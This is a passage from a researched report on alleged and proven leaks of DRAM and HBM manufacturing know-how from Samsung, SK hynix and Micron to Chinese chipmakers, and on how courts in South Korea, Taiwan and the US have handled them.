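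The dates also don't quite fit. According to the prosecution, CXMT had prepared a recipe based on Samsung's by September 2016, but Jeon places Wang's demand in the following three months. Park's notes may have arrived later than the prosecution believes, or Wang may have wanted more information than the twelve pages contained. After ten years, Jeon could also have misremembered the months.

Jeon is more convincing about equipment, which was his profession. In 2018 CXMT committed 1.5 trillion won to a "one-pass investment", in which a chipmaker orders all the machines for its target capacity at once. A newcomer would normally buy a small line first, see which machines work, then order more. Jeon testified that nobody could take that risk without a recipe certain to succeed, and that he was "100 percent sure" it was Samsung's. His testimony incriminates him as well as CXMT, and investigators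 can check the purchase. However, state investors willing to wait for returns might have accepted a larger risk than Samsung would have.

His claim that CXMT had no plan for its own research deserves less weight. The company was only a few months old and was unlikely to have a laboratory yet, and he managed equipment budgets, so he was not well placed to know all of its directors' plans. CXMT also acquired Qimonda's patents and hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who knew Qimonda's memory cell, which suggests it did not rely on Samsung for everything.

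CXMT has not answered these allegations in any detail. According to Heekyong Yang's 2025 Reuters report, *S. Korea Charges 10 with Leaking DRAM Technology to China's CXMT*, the company declined to comment when prosecutors announced the indictments. It also did not immediately respond to Bloomberg after Kim's retrial. In 2019 CXMT claimed to have designed its first DDR4 chip entirely in-house, and in its prospectus it attributes its core technologies to independent research. Its silence is not an admission, since a company in its position has legal reasons not to comment.

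In their announcement, prosecutors accused CXMT of illicitly obtaining and using Samsung's technology, but the defendants in the reported cases are all individuals. The reports mention no charge against the company, Wang or the chief technology officer. CXMT has therefore not had to present a defence, and no court has decided whether the company is guilty.

### What a recipe saves

A recipe gives the order of the steps, which is difficult to work out because each step affects the ones before and after it. For example, a film that needs high heat must go on before any material the heat would damage. An engineer who gets the order wrong may not find out until the finished chip fails its tests, hundreds of steps later.

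A recipe also provides settings that are known to work. If a deposition step has four settings (temperature, pressure, gas ratio and time) and each has five plausible values, there are 625 combinations for that step alone. Engineers understand the physics and can plan their experiments well enough to avoid trying them all, but they still use up wafers and time, and a setting that looks fine on its own can ruin a later step. A recipe gives engineers one of those combinations and a rough idea of where to look if it does not work.

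Prosecutors say that after CXMT obtained Samsung's recipe, it wrote its own, which included specific suppliers and equipment models. With this information, a company can order machines while it is still building the factory and avoid buying unsuitable ones. Jeon needed this information for his job, which helps explain how someone who did not develop chips could use a stolen process.

A competitor would struggle to get any of this from a finished chip. A teardown shows which films are on the chip and how thick they are, but some films leave no trace. For example, it may reveal that Samsung used quadruple patterning, but not the gas mixture or cleaning steps that made the patterning reliable.

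### What a recipe lacks

A recipe includes the step of printing a pattern but not the pattern itself. As Tom's Hardware points out, a newcomer also needs the cell structure, the masks and the design rules. The cell structure is the arrangement of the transistor, the capacitor and their wiring. Masks are the plates that carry the pattern for each printed layer. The design rules give circuit designers the minimum width and spacing of lines that the factory can make reliably.

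CXMT could get what it needed to design a DRAM chip from sources other than Samsung. Qimonda's design gave it a type of cell much like Samsung's. A teardown TechInsights published in 2017 gave the spacing of the three main sets of lines in Samsung's 18 nm chip. CXMT's own engineers could draw the circuits. Its claim to have designed its first DDR4 chip in-house could therefore be true even if a stolen process helped it make the chip.

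CXMT would also need to change the settings, because two machines rarely behave identically. If its etching machine removed material 5% faster than Samsung's, a step timed to make a hole 1,000 nanometres deep would go 50 nanometres too far and might break through the layer below. Prosecutors say CXMT adjusted the stolen data to suit its own equipment and tested the results. This required real engineering, although correcting a recipe that nearly works is much easier than writing a new one.

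Another South Korean case concerns how to build a chip factory, which a recipe does not explain. In 2023, according to The Straits Times, prosecutors accused a different former Samsung executive of stealing blueprints and designs to copy an entire chip plant in China. He denied the accusation. A separate investigation concerns Chengdu Gaozhen, another Chinese start-up, which allegedly tried to use Samsung's DRAM process. These cases suggest that the people behind other Chinese projects, not just CXMT, saw Samsung's process as the quickest way into DRAM. Neither case has so far been linked to a Chinese product as important as CXMT's.

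### Which of CXMT's processes used it?

Prosecutors connect the theft to CXMT's mass production of 10-nanometre-class DRAM in 2023, the first by a Chinese company. According to Jacobs, in *Ten former Samsung employees charged over DRAM technology leak to China*, they call this "difficult to explain" without Samsung's process. This is weaker evidence than the notes and photographs, because CXMT also had Qimonda's design, a large budget and many experienced engineers.

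The measurements give some support to the prosecutors' choice of process. The cells in CXMT's G3 are almost exactly the same size as those in Samsung's 18 nm DRAM, while the cells in CXMT's first process, G1, are about 70% larger. Samsung's sequence would therefore fit G3 better than G1. But two firms that independently develop the same generation of DRAM will also have cells of similar size, so the match does not show that CXMT copied anything.

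Samsung's recipe may have helped CXMT develop G1 too. CXMT made its one-pass investment in 2018 and began selling DDR4 made with G1 in 2019. If Jeon is right that the investment depended on Samsung's recipe, the recipe must have influenced CXMT's first production line. CXMT could have followed much of Samsung's order of steps while printing wider lines, which were easier to make. This would also explain why Kim's group was working on an 18 nm process in 2016 but the first product had 22.5 nm lines.

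Prosecutors estimate that the leak cost Samsung about 5 trillion won in sales in 2024, and put the total damage to Samsung and others at tens of trillions. They based the 2024 estimate on changes in market share. But Samsung also competes with SK hynix and Micron, and CXMT would probably have sold some DRAM even without the recipe, so the 2024 figure is better read as an upper estimate of that year's harm.

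### The prosecutors' link to HBM

Prosecutors also say that the stolen technology laid the groundwork for CXMT's development of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The headline on one published version of the Reuters report says the defendants were accused of providing HBM technology, but the article and the reported findings against Kim and Jeon describe only DRAM processes.

HBM consists of stacked DRAM dies, so a firm must be able to make good DRAM before it can make HBM. If Samsung's recipe helped CXMT produce 18 nm DRAM, it also helped the company reach the point where HBM was worth attempting. CXMT's engineers gained experience on a working production line, and sales of ordinary DRAM eventually funded further research.

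But CXMT reportedly makes its HBM3 dies on G4, its 16 nm process, which has cells a fifth smaller than G3's. Some of the steps CXMT took from Samsung may have survived in G4, perhaps with different settings. Others must have changed, and no published source shows how many of the 615 remain. The 2016 recipe becomes less useful to CXMT's engineers as the company moves further from the 18 nm process.

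Judging by its reported contents, the recipe does not help with stacking. It describes how to make ordinary DRAM on a wafer, not how to add through-silicon vias, thin the wafers or bond the dies. Adding the vias would even disrupt a copied recipe. If CXMT makes them before the metal wiring, as SK hynix does, it has to check that the extra etching and copper do not damage the transistors already on the wafer. CXMT must have learned these steps another way, whether from its own experiments, equipment suppliers or people who had made HBM elsewhere.

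## Has know-how specific to stacked memory leaked?

No court is known to have found that a Chinese firm obtained another company's methods for stacking memory. South Korean courts have convicted people of leaking SK hynix's know-how for making the individual chips, and police have alleged one attempt to take HBM process data abroad.

| Who took the material | What they took | Chinese firm involved | Status |
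|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of Mujin Electronics, a supplier | Cleaning recipes and transistor technology | CXMT | Final convictions, June 2025 |
| SK hynix defect analyst | Solutions to chip manufacturing problems | Huawei, her next employer | Five years in prison on appeal, May 2025 |
| SK hynix employee in China | Image-sensor secrets and a lecture on wafer bonding | Huawei's HiSilicon and one other | Guilty over image sensors, acquitted over bonding |
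| Former employees of a supplier | HBM process data, according to police | Not named | Arrests in May 2025, no verdict reported |

### Mujin Electronics

Mujin, a South Korean equipment maker, developed wafer-cleaning machines with SK hynix, which had 350 to 400 of them on its production lines, according to the Korean trade site TheElec. In May 2017 Mujin began exporting cleaning machines to CXMT. The vice-president in charge of Mujin's equipment business, surnamed Shin, then led efforts to recruit Korean engineers and collect technical information for new machines.

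Korea JoongAng Daily, citing court rulings, reports that in March 2019 a Mujin employee entered an SK hynix plant with a USB drive hidden in a sock and saved images of SK hynix's cleaning recipes from the control screen of a working machine. The employee took 15 recipes in all, which were then emailed to someone at CXMT. Mujin later sold CXMT seven of the jointly developed machines for 37.7 billion won ($27.9 million), although SK hynix had refused its consent because it feared a leak.

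A chip factory cleans its wafers repeatedly between other steps, and the wrong chemical, temperature or time can leave residue or damage the pattern. A cleaning machine is therefore worth more to a newcomer if it comes with recipes proven at SK hynix. That gave Mujin a commercial reason to take them.

The case also covered high-k metal gate, a technology for faster transistors, and drawings of a Samsung subsidiary's cleaning machine. Mujin got the drawings through the subsidiary's former employees. The machine dries wafers with high-pressure carbon dioxide. An ordinary liquid pulls on tall, thin structures as it dries and can make them lean against each other. Supercritical carbon dioxide, in which liquid and gas are no longer distinct, has no surface tension and avoids the problem. This matters for DRAM because its capacitors are many times taller than they are wide.

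Mujin's staff said that the company owned the technology. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix Semiconductor Technology Leak to China* reports that the trial court rejected this defence for most of the charges in September 2023. The defence was somewhat plausible, because two companies that develop a machine together can easily disagree about who owns what they learned, but it doesn't readily explain why the USB drive was in a sock.

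The Asia Business Daily's *Prison Sentence Finalized for Vice President of SK hynix Partner Company* reports the final sentences. Shin received 18 months in prison, three colleagues received between 12 and 18 months, and the company was fined 1 billion won, less than 3% of the price of the seven machines. The employee with the USB drive received an eight-month suspended sentence and seems to be the defendant the trial court had acquitted.

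According to prosecutors in the Samsung cases, a supplier gave CXMT SK hynix's process information in return for equipment orders. That supplier may well be Mujin. domain-b's *South Korea indicts 10 in multi-trillion won chip espionage* dates the leak to 2020, and the leaks in the Mujin case ran from August 2018 to June 2020. If so, the prosecutors' statement is not evidence of another leak.

None of the technology described in the Mujin case is specific to stacking. Faster transistors could help an HBM die as well as an ordinary one. A stack maker also has to clean its wafers before bonding them, but the accounts do not link the 15 recipes to that step. The case is more useful as a model of how stacking know-how could leak, because a company that makes bonding or moulding machines also sends engineers into its customers' plants, sees their settings and wants to sell the same machine to those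 customers' competitors.

SK hynix also found it hard to punish its supplier, Mujin. It stopped developing machines with Mujin, but could not find a replacement at first and kept using Mujin's equipment in its M16 factory, TheElec reports.

### The defect analyst who moved to Huawei

A Chinese woman joined SK hynix in 2013, where she analysed defects, and left for Huawei in June 2022. According to The Korea Times (2024), police accused her of printing more than 3,000 sheets about front-end manufacturing (the work done on the wafer before packaging) and carrying them out in bags. She denied it. In May 2025, an appeal court raised her sentence from 18 months to five years. IANS's *Chinese ex-SK hynix worker sentenced to 5 years in prison* puts the printed material at about 4,000 pages and describes it as solutions to manufacturing problems.

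A record of failures and fixes like this would be very valuable to a competitor. The appeal court said the material had not been recovered, but the reports do not say whether Huawei used or even received it. They describe it as knowledge of how to make chips and do not mention stacking.

### The lecture on wafer bonding

The case closest to HBM involves Kim, an SK hynix employee in China who decided in February 2022 to move to HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design unit. He took his work laptop home to prepare his résumé. In May he opened a 2019 lecture on wafer bonding from the company's document system and took 77 photos of it with an iPad, according to the indictment described in The Asia Business Daily's *Ex-SK Hynix Employee Took 77 Photos of HBM Technology on iPad*. SK hynix had blocked USB drives but did nothing to stop employees from photographing their screens.

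HiSilicon mainly wanted Kim for image sensors, the chips that capture pictures in phone cameras. In March, two months before he photographed the bonding lecture, he sent its recruiters a résumé that drew on SK hynix's image-sensor secrets. HiSilicon put his move on hold. In August he sent another Chinese company a résumé with similar material, and SK hynix later caught him in an internal audit. The indictment did not say that he had passed the lecture directly to any Chinese company.

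The courts sentenced Kim to 18 months in prison over the image-sensor secrets but acquitted him over the bonding material. South Korea's Industrial Technology Protection Act covers advanced technologies that the government has listed in an official notice. The trial court held that the list did not cover the bonding technology in Kim's files, and the Seoul High Court agreed, according to *Former SK Hanik Employee Who Stole Trade Secrets* (Baek, 2026). Korea JoongAng Daily says the method was not a designated technology when Kim took the files. It dates the High Court's ruling to April 2026, although other Korean media described the ruling as recent in August.

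The acquittal therefore depended on the legal status of the technology. It does not mean that the lecture was worthless or that Kim never photographed it. He admitted his guilt on appeal, but his conviction is not evidence that Huawei learned hybrid bonding from SK hynix. The Tom's Hardware headline *Former SK hynix employee transferred advanced chip packaging technologies to Huawei* goes further than the indictment, though the article adds that HiSilicon had not asked for any specific technology.

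### From image sensors to HBM

An image-sensor maker can build the light-sensitive layer and the circuits that read it on different wafers, then join the wafers by hybrid bonding. The lecture covered this wafer-to-wafer method, which also suits flash memory. HBM makers are interested in hybrid bonding because it removes the gap that solder bumps need, and taller stacks leave little room for that gap. If the height limit stayed at 775 micrometres, a stack of 20 DRAM dies on a base die would have less than 37 micrometres for each layer, including the joint.

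Much of the work, such as polishing surfaces and keeping them clean, is the same for image sensors and HBM. But a maker that wants to stack only dies that pass testing must cut up the wafer before stacking. Cutting throws off particles, and the maker then has to place each thin die separately and accurately. A lecture about joining whole wafers would cover few of these problems.

It would be more relevant to Huawei's own HBM design, which joins five whole wafers. Kim hoped to work for HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary, so the resemblance is notable. But it is weak evidence of a leak, because the Chinese firm YMTC has joined whole wafers in volume production for years, and Huawei could probably learn far more from YMTC than from 77 photographs of a lecture.

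Even SK hynix has been very slow to turn its knowledge of hybrid bonding into a product. One of its packaging engineers tested a hybrid-bonded HBM sample in 2018, a year before the lecture, according to SEMI's *Biography PKG Tutorial 2026* (2026), a speaker's profile from the industry association's packaging course. In 2026 the company was still using solder in its HBM. A competitor could have learned about some of the difficulties from the lecture, but not nearly enough to make HBM at a good yield.

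### The airport arrest of May 2025

In May 2025, news reports described the arrest of a man who was about to fly to China with HBM secrets. Fan and Li, in *South Korea intercepts SK Hynix HBM China-bound tech leak*, identify him as Mr Kim, a former employee of a subcontractor, and say that police stopped him at Incheon airport with SK hynix's HBM packaging technology.

The Asia Business Daily's *Capillary Manufacturing Technology in Semiconductor Packaging* gives a more detailed account, with a different airport and technology. It reports that police arrested a man in his forties at Gimpo airport after the airline held his flight for about eight minutes. He had worked for a company that makes capillaries, the fine tools that guide metal wire from a chip to the board beneath it. It was the first time South Korean police had used an urgent arrest, which needs no warrant, in a technology leak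 case. They obtained a warrant and handed him over to prosecutors in custody about two weeks later.

These accounts probably describe the same arrest. In both, the same Seoul police unit caught a supplier's former employee just before he left for China. The Asia Business Daily's *Nearly 40 Trillion Won Market Nearly Compromised* also presents the first urgent arrest as a leak of HBM technology. But the dies in an HBM stack are connected by vias and solder, not wires. If the man took only technology for wire-bonding capillaries, the case has little to do with stacking, even though SK hynix and Samsung buy the company's tools.

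In January 2026 the police made a more serious allegation. They said that in May 2025 they had caught four former employees of an SK hynix partner company trying to leak important HBM process data abroad, according to BizHankook's *The Culprit is an Insider*, which also mentions an emergency arrest. The four may be the capillary suspect and his associates, or this may be a separate case involving real HBM data. Until a court describes the files, this remains an allegation of an attempt, and the police do not say in this account that any data reached China.

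Some reports confused the suspect with the Kim who had applied to HiSilicon, which made the evidence look stronger. Tom's Hardware's *Suspected SK hynix HBM tech leaker arrested boarding flight to China* says the man at the airport had 11,000 images and had cited stolen documents in applications to Chinese firms. Notebookcheck attributes the 11,000 pages to the employee of SK hynix's Chinese subsidiary, whom prosecutors indicted the same month. The shared surname, one of the most common in South Korea, presumably caused the mistake.

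None of the reported cases involves the theft of a machine for bonding HBM dies, but Korea JoongAng Daily mentions a leak of polishing technology. One person in that case was offered a salary of about 380 million won, a 10 percent stake in the company and the title of president. Hybrid bonding requires polishing, but chipmakers also polish ordinary wafers many times, and the newspaper does not say what this process was for.

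### What people and suppliers can lawfully bring

CXMT can learn about stacking memory without theft, by hiring someone who has done it before. An engineer who knows that a certain type of underfill always leaves voids in narrow gaps can save a new employer months of experiments by advising against it.

South Korean companies can sometimes prevent such a move. In 2024 a Seoul court barred a former SK hynix researcher from working on HBM at Micron. It reasoned that leaked information could greatly shorten the time Micron needed to match SK hynix, according to The Asia Business Daily's *If HBM Technology Leaks, Competitiveness Severely Damaged...Growing Calls for Stricter Penalties*. The ban was a precaution, and the court did not find that the researcher had stolen anything. Its reasoning suggests that HBM know-how can be valuable even to a firm that already makes excellent DRAM, and CXMT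 would have more to gain than Micron. Such an injunction is harder to enforce against someone who has moved to China.

High pay is poor evidence of theft. In one leak case reviewed by Korea JoongAng Daily, an engineer's annual pay rose from about 71 million won to 320 million after moving to China. But a firm that is years behind and short of experienced people might offer that much for skill alone, especially if the engineer may never be able to work in South Korea again. Brokers take a risk too, as BizHankook reports that police froze about 2.34 billion won belonging to suspects who had earned commissions by sending semiconductor engineers abroad.

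Foreign suppliers also sell to CXMT openly. Mirae, a South Korean maker of equipment for testing and other late production steps, announced an order from CXMT for inspection machines worth 3.52 billion won, its second in three weeks. The order equalled 13% of its sales in the previous year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Mirae Industry Wins Additional 3.52 Billion Won Inspection Equipment Order*. The announcement doesn't indicate whether the machines are for HBM. A supplier normally installs such equipment, trains the operators and helps them find settings that work.

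Suppliers of materials can help in a similar way. A company that sells moulding compound needs to know the size of the gaps the compound must fill and the temperature the dies can withstand. If a trial leaves voids, the company will usually suggest another mixture or a slower injection. It may have learned to do this at SK hynix or Samsung, and its engineers may find it hard to separate their own experience from a customer's confidential settings. The dispute over Mujin's claim to own the cleaning technology concerned the same distinction, and the copied recipes made the dispute much worse.

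### CXMT and MR-MUF

*CXMT adopts SK Hynix's MR-MUF tech to close China's HBM gap* (Chen and Li) reports that CXMT chose SK hynix's stacking method, MR-MUF, for the HBM3 it planned to mass-produce in 2026. A plan to use the same method does not establish that the technology came from SK hynix, though the title could suggest it.

Hybrid bonding is not ready for volume production, so CXMT, as a new HBM maker, had to choose between MR-MUF and the film that Samsung and Micron use. MR-MUF is faster and, SK hynix claims, better at carrying heat away. Packaging companies had used both mass reflow and moulded underfill on ordinary chips before SK hynix applied them to HBM. CXMT could have learned all this from public sources.

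CXMT's choice of MR-MUF is weak evidence that it has SK hynix's stacking secrets. Suppose someone thought there was a 10% chance that CXMT had them, and that a firm with the secrets would certainly use MR-MUF. If a firm without them would choose MR-MUF half the time, learning of CXMT's choice should raise the estimate from 10% to about 18%. If a firm without them would choose it 80% of the time, the estimate should rise only to about 12%.

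The choice is also slight evidence that Samsung's stacking method did not leak. Samsung was CXMT's best-documented source of stolen know-how, and engineers who brought Samsung's HBM process with them would have known the film method.

Even with SK hynix's settings, CXMT would need a moulding compound that suited them, and SK hynix keeps its materials secret. CXMT could buy a different compound and adjust the process by trial and error, which would be consistent with its low reported yields. CXMT has not said which method it uses for HBM3E, so the plan for HBM3 may not describe the product its customers are now testing.

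## What have the courts been able to prove and punish?

Courts in South Korea, Taiwan and the United States have convicted engineers and suppliers of stealing DRAM technology to benefit Chinese chipmakers. In the reported cases, no court has convicted any of those chipmakers. The United States came closest when it put Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned DRAM maker, on trial over technology from Micron. The judge acquitted Jinhua, even though the Taiwanese firm developing its DRAM had already pleaded guilty to theft.

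### Micron's files and the contract with Fujian Jinhua

Micron bought the Taiwanese DRAM maker Rexchip in about 2013 and turned it into a subsidiary. Chen Zhengkun, the subsidiary's president, was responsible for making Micron's 25 nm DRAM. In 2015 he left for United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese foundry that made logic chips to its customers' designs and had no advanced DRAM technology.

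UMC put Chen in charge of negotiating a contract with Jinhua. UMC would develop a DRAM process, and Jinhua would buy the equipment, pay UMC as the work progressed and mass-produce the chips. The two firms would jointly own the technology. EMSNow's *UMC and US Department of Justice reach Plea Agreement*, which carries UMC's statement, dates the final contract to May 2016. Taiwan's economics ministry had approved it the month before, so the contract itself was legal.

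In its 2018 indictment, *United States of America v. United Microelectronics Corporation*, the US Department of Justice alleged that Chen recruited two engineers from Micron's subsidiary, He Jianting (known as J.T. Ho) and Wang Yungming (Kenny Wang). Ho allegedly took confidential files when he left in October 2015, and Wang sent him more while still working at Micron. In the weeks before his own departure in April 2016, Wang allegedly copied over 900 files to USB drives and a personal Google account, then ran deletion software on his laptop. He told Micron that he was joining his family's business but went straight to UMC.

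Four of the documents totaled more than 1,100 pages. Three described Micron's complete manufacturing processes for three successive generations of DRAM. The fourth explained why Micron had changed particular steps between generations, which could save an engineer from repeating the experiments that led to those changes. The files also included a spreadsheet of design rules, which a process recipe lacks. If the allegations are right, the files held far more information than the 12 handwritten pages in the Samsung case.

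Prosecutors valued the secrets at between $400 million and $8.75 billion, a range too wide to be much use. They also alleged that UMC and Jinhua filed five patents and a patent application, with Ho as an inventor, containing information identical or very similar to that in Micron's process documents. If true, this is another reason to distrust patent totals as a measure of what a firm has invented.

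### What UMC admitted

UMC pleaded guilty in October 2020 to one count of trade secret theft. The US Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case* summarises the facts UMC admitted. These are better evidence than the indictment because UMC admitted them against its own interest.

Ho and Wang brought Micron's confidential information to UMC. When UMC's own IT department found some of it on Ho's computer, Chen approved two laptops that were not connected to the company network, so that employees could keep using the material unnoticed. Wang used one of Micron's files to adjust UMC's design rules. When Taiwanese investigators searched the offices in February 2017, Ho and Wang asked a colleague to hide papers, USB drives and a laptop. The investigators recovered only one of the two off-network laptops. That month, Chen became president of Jinhua.

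These admissions are narrower than the indictment. They cover the use of one file to adjust the design rules, whereas prosecutors had listed eight trade secrets, and they don't state that Jinhua's managers knew about the theft. Latham & Watkins maintains that many of the allegations were unsupported. The firm defended UMC, so it is not a neutral source, but prosecutors did drop the other charges. They also had a reason to be lenient, because they wanted UMC's help against Jinhua.

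UMC paid a $60 million fine, then the second largest in an American criminal trade secret case and equal to 15% of the prosecutors' lowest valuation of the secrets. In November 2021 it also agreed to pay Micron an undisclosed sum, according to Law360's *United States of America v. United Microelectronics Corporation et al*. By then, a Taiwanese court had convicted UMC engineers over the same events. The court found that the purpose was to shorten development times, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Air Freight News, *Engineers found guilty of stealing Micron secrets for China*.

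### Why Jinhua was acquitted

In closing arguments in September 2023, prosecutors claimed that three Jinhua executives had conspired to steal Micron's technology, according to Law360's *USA v. United Microelectronics Corporation et al*. Judge Maxine Chesney, who heard the case without a jury, acquitted the company on 27 February 2024 of economic espionage, conspiracy to commit it, and conspiracy to steal trade secrets.

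The judge concluded that prosecutors had failed to prove that Jinhua misappropriated Micron data that had allegedly passed through UMC, according to *Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case*, a Bloomberg report in Air Freight News. She ruled orally, and Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024) notes that her one-page written order does not discuss her reasons. The order therefore does not show whether she doubted that the secrets had reached Jinhua, that its managers knew they were stolen, or that the managers had agreed to the theft.

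Chesney acquitted Jinhua of conspiring to commit both economic espionage and ordinary trade secret theft. Of the two, only economic espionage requires proof that the defendant knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government, so the lack of a proven link to the Chinese state cannot fully explain the acquittals.

The weakest part of the case seems to be the evidence that Jinhua knew the technology was stolen. Prosecutors themselves said that Ho and Wang took the files from Micron to UMC, that the contract made UMC responsible for the research, and that Chen worked for UMC until February 2017. Jinhua's managers could have believed they were paying for UMC's own work. But prosecutors also alleged that Chen spoke at a California recruiting fair in October 2016, which both companies attended, and said UMC had transferred "its 25nm DRAM chip" to Jinhua. Because UMC had no history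 in DRAM and Chen had run Micron's 25 nm plant, a careful listener might well have become suspicious, but suspicion isn't enough for a criminal conviction.

Chen could have told the court in San Francisco what Jinhua knew. But Chen, Ho and Wang never appeared there, and the United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan or China. UMC's cooperation evidently did not make up for their missing testimony.

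Micron and Jinhua had settled their own dispute in December 2023 and dropped all claims against each other. Micron had commercial reasons to settle, because China had barred its chips from critical infrastructure that May. The settlement came three months after closing arguments, so it could not have caused any lack of evidence at the trial. Jinhua welcomed the verdict and said it had always operated within the law, Yicai reported. A separate US civil suit, which sought to stop Jinhua from exporting products made with the allegedly stolen secrets, was still open in May 2024, according to Law360's *United Microelectronics Corp*.

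### The Entity listing and what Jinhua makes now

The US government had done most of its damage to Jinhua long before the verdict. In 2018 the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List, so American firms needed a licence to sell to it. The department, as quoted by Global Times, cited "a significant risk" that Jinhua would become involved in activities against US national security interests. Officials can find such a risk without proving theft, and an acquittal doesn't disprove it.

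Jinhua's $6 billion plant was then within months of full-scale production. The company could no longer buy American tools, and foreign suppliers and engineers left. Jinhua told the court that the listing threatened its existence.

Jinhua survived by serving one main customer. Tom's Hardware reports that it now makes custom DDR4 on a 25 nm process, at 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, and sells about 90% of it to Huawei. CXMT, which started production a year after the listing, can make about 300,000 wafers a month. The listing must explain some of the difference, but foreign toolmakers also helped CXMT for longer, and CXMT had a much wider market.

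The 25 nm figure is not evidence that Jinhua uses Micron's process, despite the resemblance. Companies use process names loosely, and Jinhua has done several years of its own work since Micron's process. A teardown comparing the cells, films and doping could provide better evidence, although even a close match would not show how Jinhua acquired the technology.

### Convicted carriers and unconvicted firms

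An older American case ended similarly. In 2012 prosecutors charged Pangang Group over DuPont's method for making a white pigment, the first time they had charged a Chinese state-owned company under the Economic Espionage Act. Walter Liew, a California engineer, had sold Pangang the technology under contracts worth about $28 million, and in 2014 a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison. Pangang argued for years that prosecutors had not properly served it with a summons and that it had sovereign immunity. The trial began on 7 July 2026. Six days later prosecutors permanently dropped the charges without explanation, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

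According to *Litigator of the Week*, a profile of the defence team, Pangang's lawyers had argued that the middlemen claimed they could legally sell the technology. Jinhua's contract with UMC allows a similar defence. A company that obtains stolen technology through an intermediary can produce a contract and an invoice and blame the intermediary, whether or not it knew the technology was stolen.

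| Technology | Convicted of taking or selling it | Alleged recipient | Outcome for the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron's DRAM process | UMC and some of its engineers | Fujian Jinhua | Acquitted in 2024 |
| DuPont's white pigment | Walter Liew | Pangang Group | Charges dropped during the trial in 2026 |
| Samsung's 18 nm DRAM process | Former Samsung employees | CXMT | No charge reported |
| SK hynix's cleaning recipes | Mujin and some of its staff | CXMT | No charge reported |

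Prosecutors can also fail to prove the connection to China when the defendant stands trial. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August a judge threw out all the espionage convictions but upheld the theft convictions, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the judge found no indication at trial that Ding intended to give secrets to anyone in the Chinese government.

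South Korean prosecutors have largely avoided these difficulties by charging the people who carried the technology. A former Samsung engineer usually has family or property in South Korea and may come home, whereas CXMT's directors have little reason to visit. South Korean courts can also punish companies, but Mujin, which they fined, is South Korean. The courts have therefore made detailed findings about individuals and almost none about the management in Hefei. Jeon gave the kind of inside account of CXMT's chief executive that American prosecutors never got from Chen, but his testimony has still not led to a reported charge against CXMT.

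### When is a leak complete?

On 15 January 2026, in case 2025Do13231, South Korea's Supreme Court made it easier to convict people who leak technology. The defendants were Kim, the former Samsung department head who went to CXMT, and others accused of leaking a supplier's designs for deposition machines. According to Financial News' *Is Stealing Technology the End of It?* (2026), they had put the drawings on a network server, passed secrets to one another and explained the parts that some of them did not fully understand.

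The lower courts had convicted the men of using trade secrets but acquitted them of acquiring and disclosing some of the material. Those courts reasoned that partners who swap secrets to use them together are not disclosing them to a third party, and that the swap was part of the use. The Supreme Court disagreed. South Korea's trade secret law lists acquiring, using and disclosing a secret separately, and the court held that each can be a separate offence.

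The difference matters most when a plan fails. Suppose two engineers exchange stolen drawings to build a machine, and police arrest them before they can use the drawings. Under the lower courts' reasoning, they are guilty only of attempted use, and a judge may reduce the sentence for an attempt. If they had exchanged the drawings with no plan to use them, they would have committed a completed offence, with no such reduction. The Supreme Court pointed out that the people who went further could therefore get the lighter punishment, according to Asia Business Daily's *Use and Acquisition/Disclosure of Trade Secrets Constitute Separate Offenses*. Under the Supreme Court's approach, the engineers have already completed the offences of disclosing and acquiring the drawings, even if they never build the machine.

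Prosecutors can now prove a completed offence from server records and messages, without showing that a chipmaking recipe ever worked in China. This suits chip technology rather well, because handing over a recipe takes minutes, while using it takes years and happens in a factory that South Korean investigators cannot enter. Prosecutors must still show that the defendant wanted unfair profit or meant to harm the secret's owner.

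The court also held that uploading the files broke both the trade secret law and the separate industrial technology law. Kim's sentence rose by only four months at the retrial. The decision probably matters more for people whom police catch early.

### Twenty years of South Korean rulings

The newspaper JoongAng Ilbo examined the rulings in every semiconductor leak case of the past 20 years under South Korea's trade secret and industrial technology laws. Korea JoongAng Daily, its English-language sister paper, published the results. The 24 cases involved 90 defendants. Courts sent 44 to prison, gave 44 suspended sentences, fined one and acquitted one.

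The prison terms averaged about two years and seven months:

| Prison term | Defendants |
|---|---|
| One year or less | 5 |
| More than one year, up to two | 18 |
| More than two years, up to three | 10 |
| More than three years, up to five | 8 |
| More than five years | 3 |

If suspended sentences and fines count as no prison time, the 89 convicted defendants received an average of about 15 months. The longest term in the table was Jeon's original seven years. After his successful appeal, only two sentences exceed five years. Judges often cite mitigating circumstances. For instance, Kim's appeal court considered that he had struggled to find work in South Korea after losing his job and had gone to China to support his family.

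Eighteen of the 24 cases had links to China, as did 82 of the 90 defendants. The China-linked cases averaged between four and five defendants each, compared with between one and two in the other cases. This fits the newspaper's description of a common pattern in which a Chinese firm recruits a senior engineer, who then brings former colleagues along. Stopping that engineer early could therefore matter much more than stopping one employee who copies files to a USB drive.

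The count includes only leaks that somebody noticed, reported and took to court. It excludes Park, the engineer who allegedly copied Samsung's recipe by hand, because he has not been tried. It also excludes anyone who memorized a process and took it to China undetected. The true number of leaks must be higher, though nobody can say by how much.

For the same reason, China's 75% share of the cases that reached judgment may not be its share of all leaks. If investigators watch moves to Chinese firms most closely, they will find more of the leaks that go there. Nineteen of the 24 cases date from the late 2010s or after, when China was expanding its chip industry quickly but South Korea was also looking harder for leaks. The near-perfect conviction rate may only mean that prosecutors bring cases they expect to win.

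### Espionage law and earlier orders

South Korea has since widened its definition of espionage, which until September 2026 covered spying for an "enemy country". Under a revised Criminal Act, in force since 13 September, people can also face an espionage charge if they collect or pass on state secrets for foreign countries or groups of foreigners that take hostile action against South Korea.

The revision may not apply often to chip engineers. It concerns state secrets, and a manufacturer's recipe is not obviously one, even if the government has listed it as national core technology. Nor is a commercial chipmaker obviously a foreign country or an equivalent organisation, though prosecutors could point to CXMT's state shareholders. Koh Dong-jin, a People Power Party lawmaker, evidently noticed this gap in the law.

 

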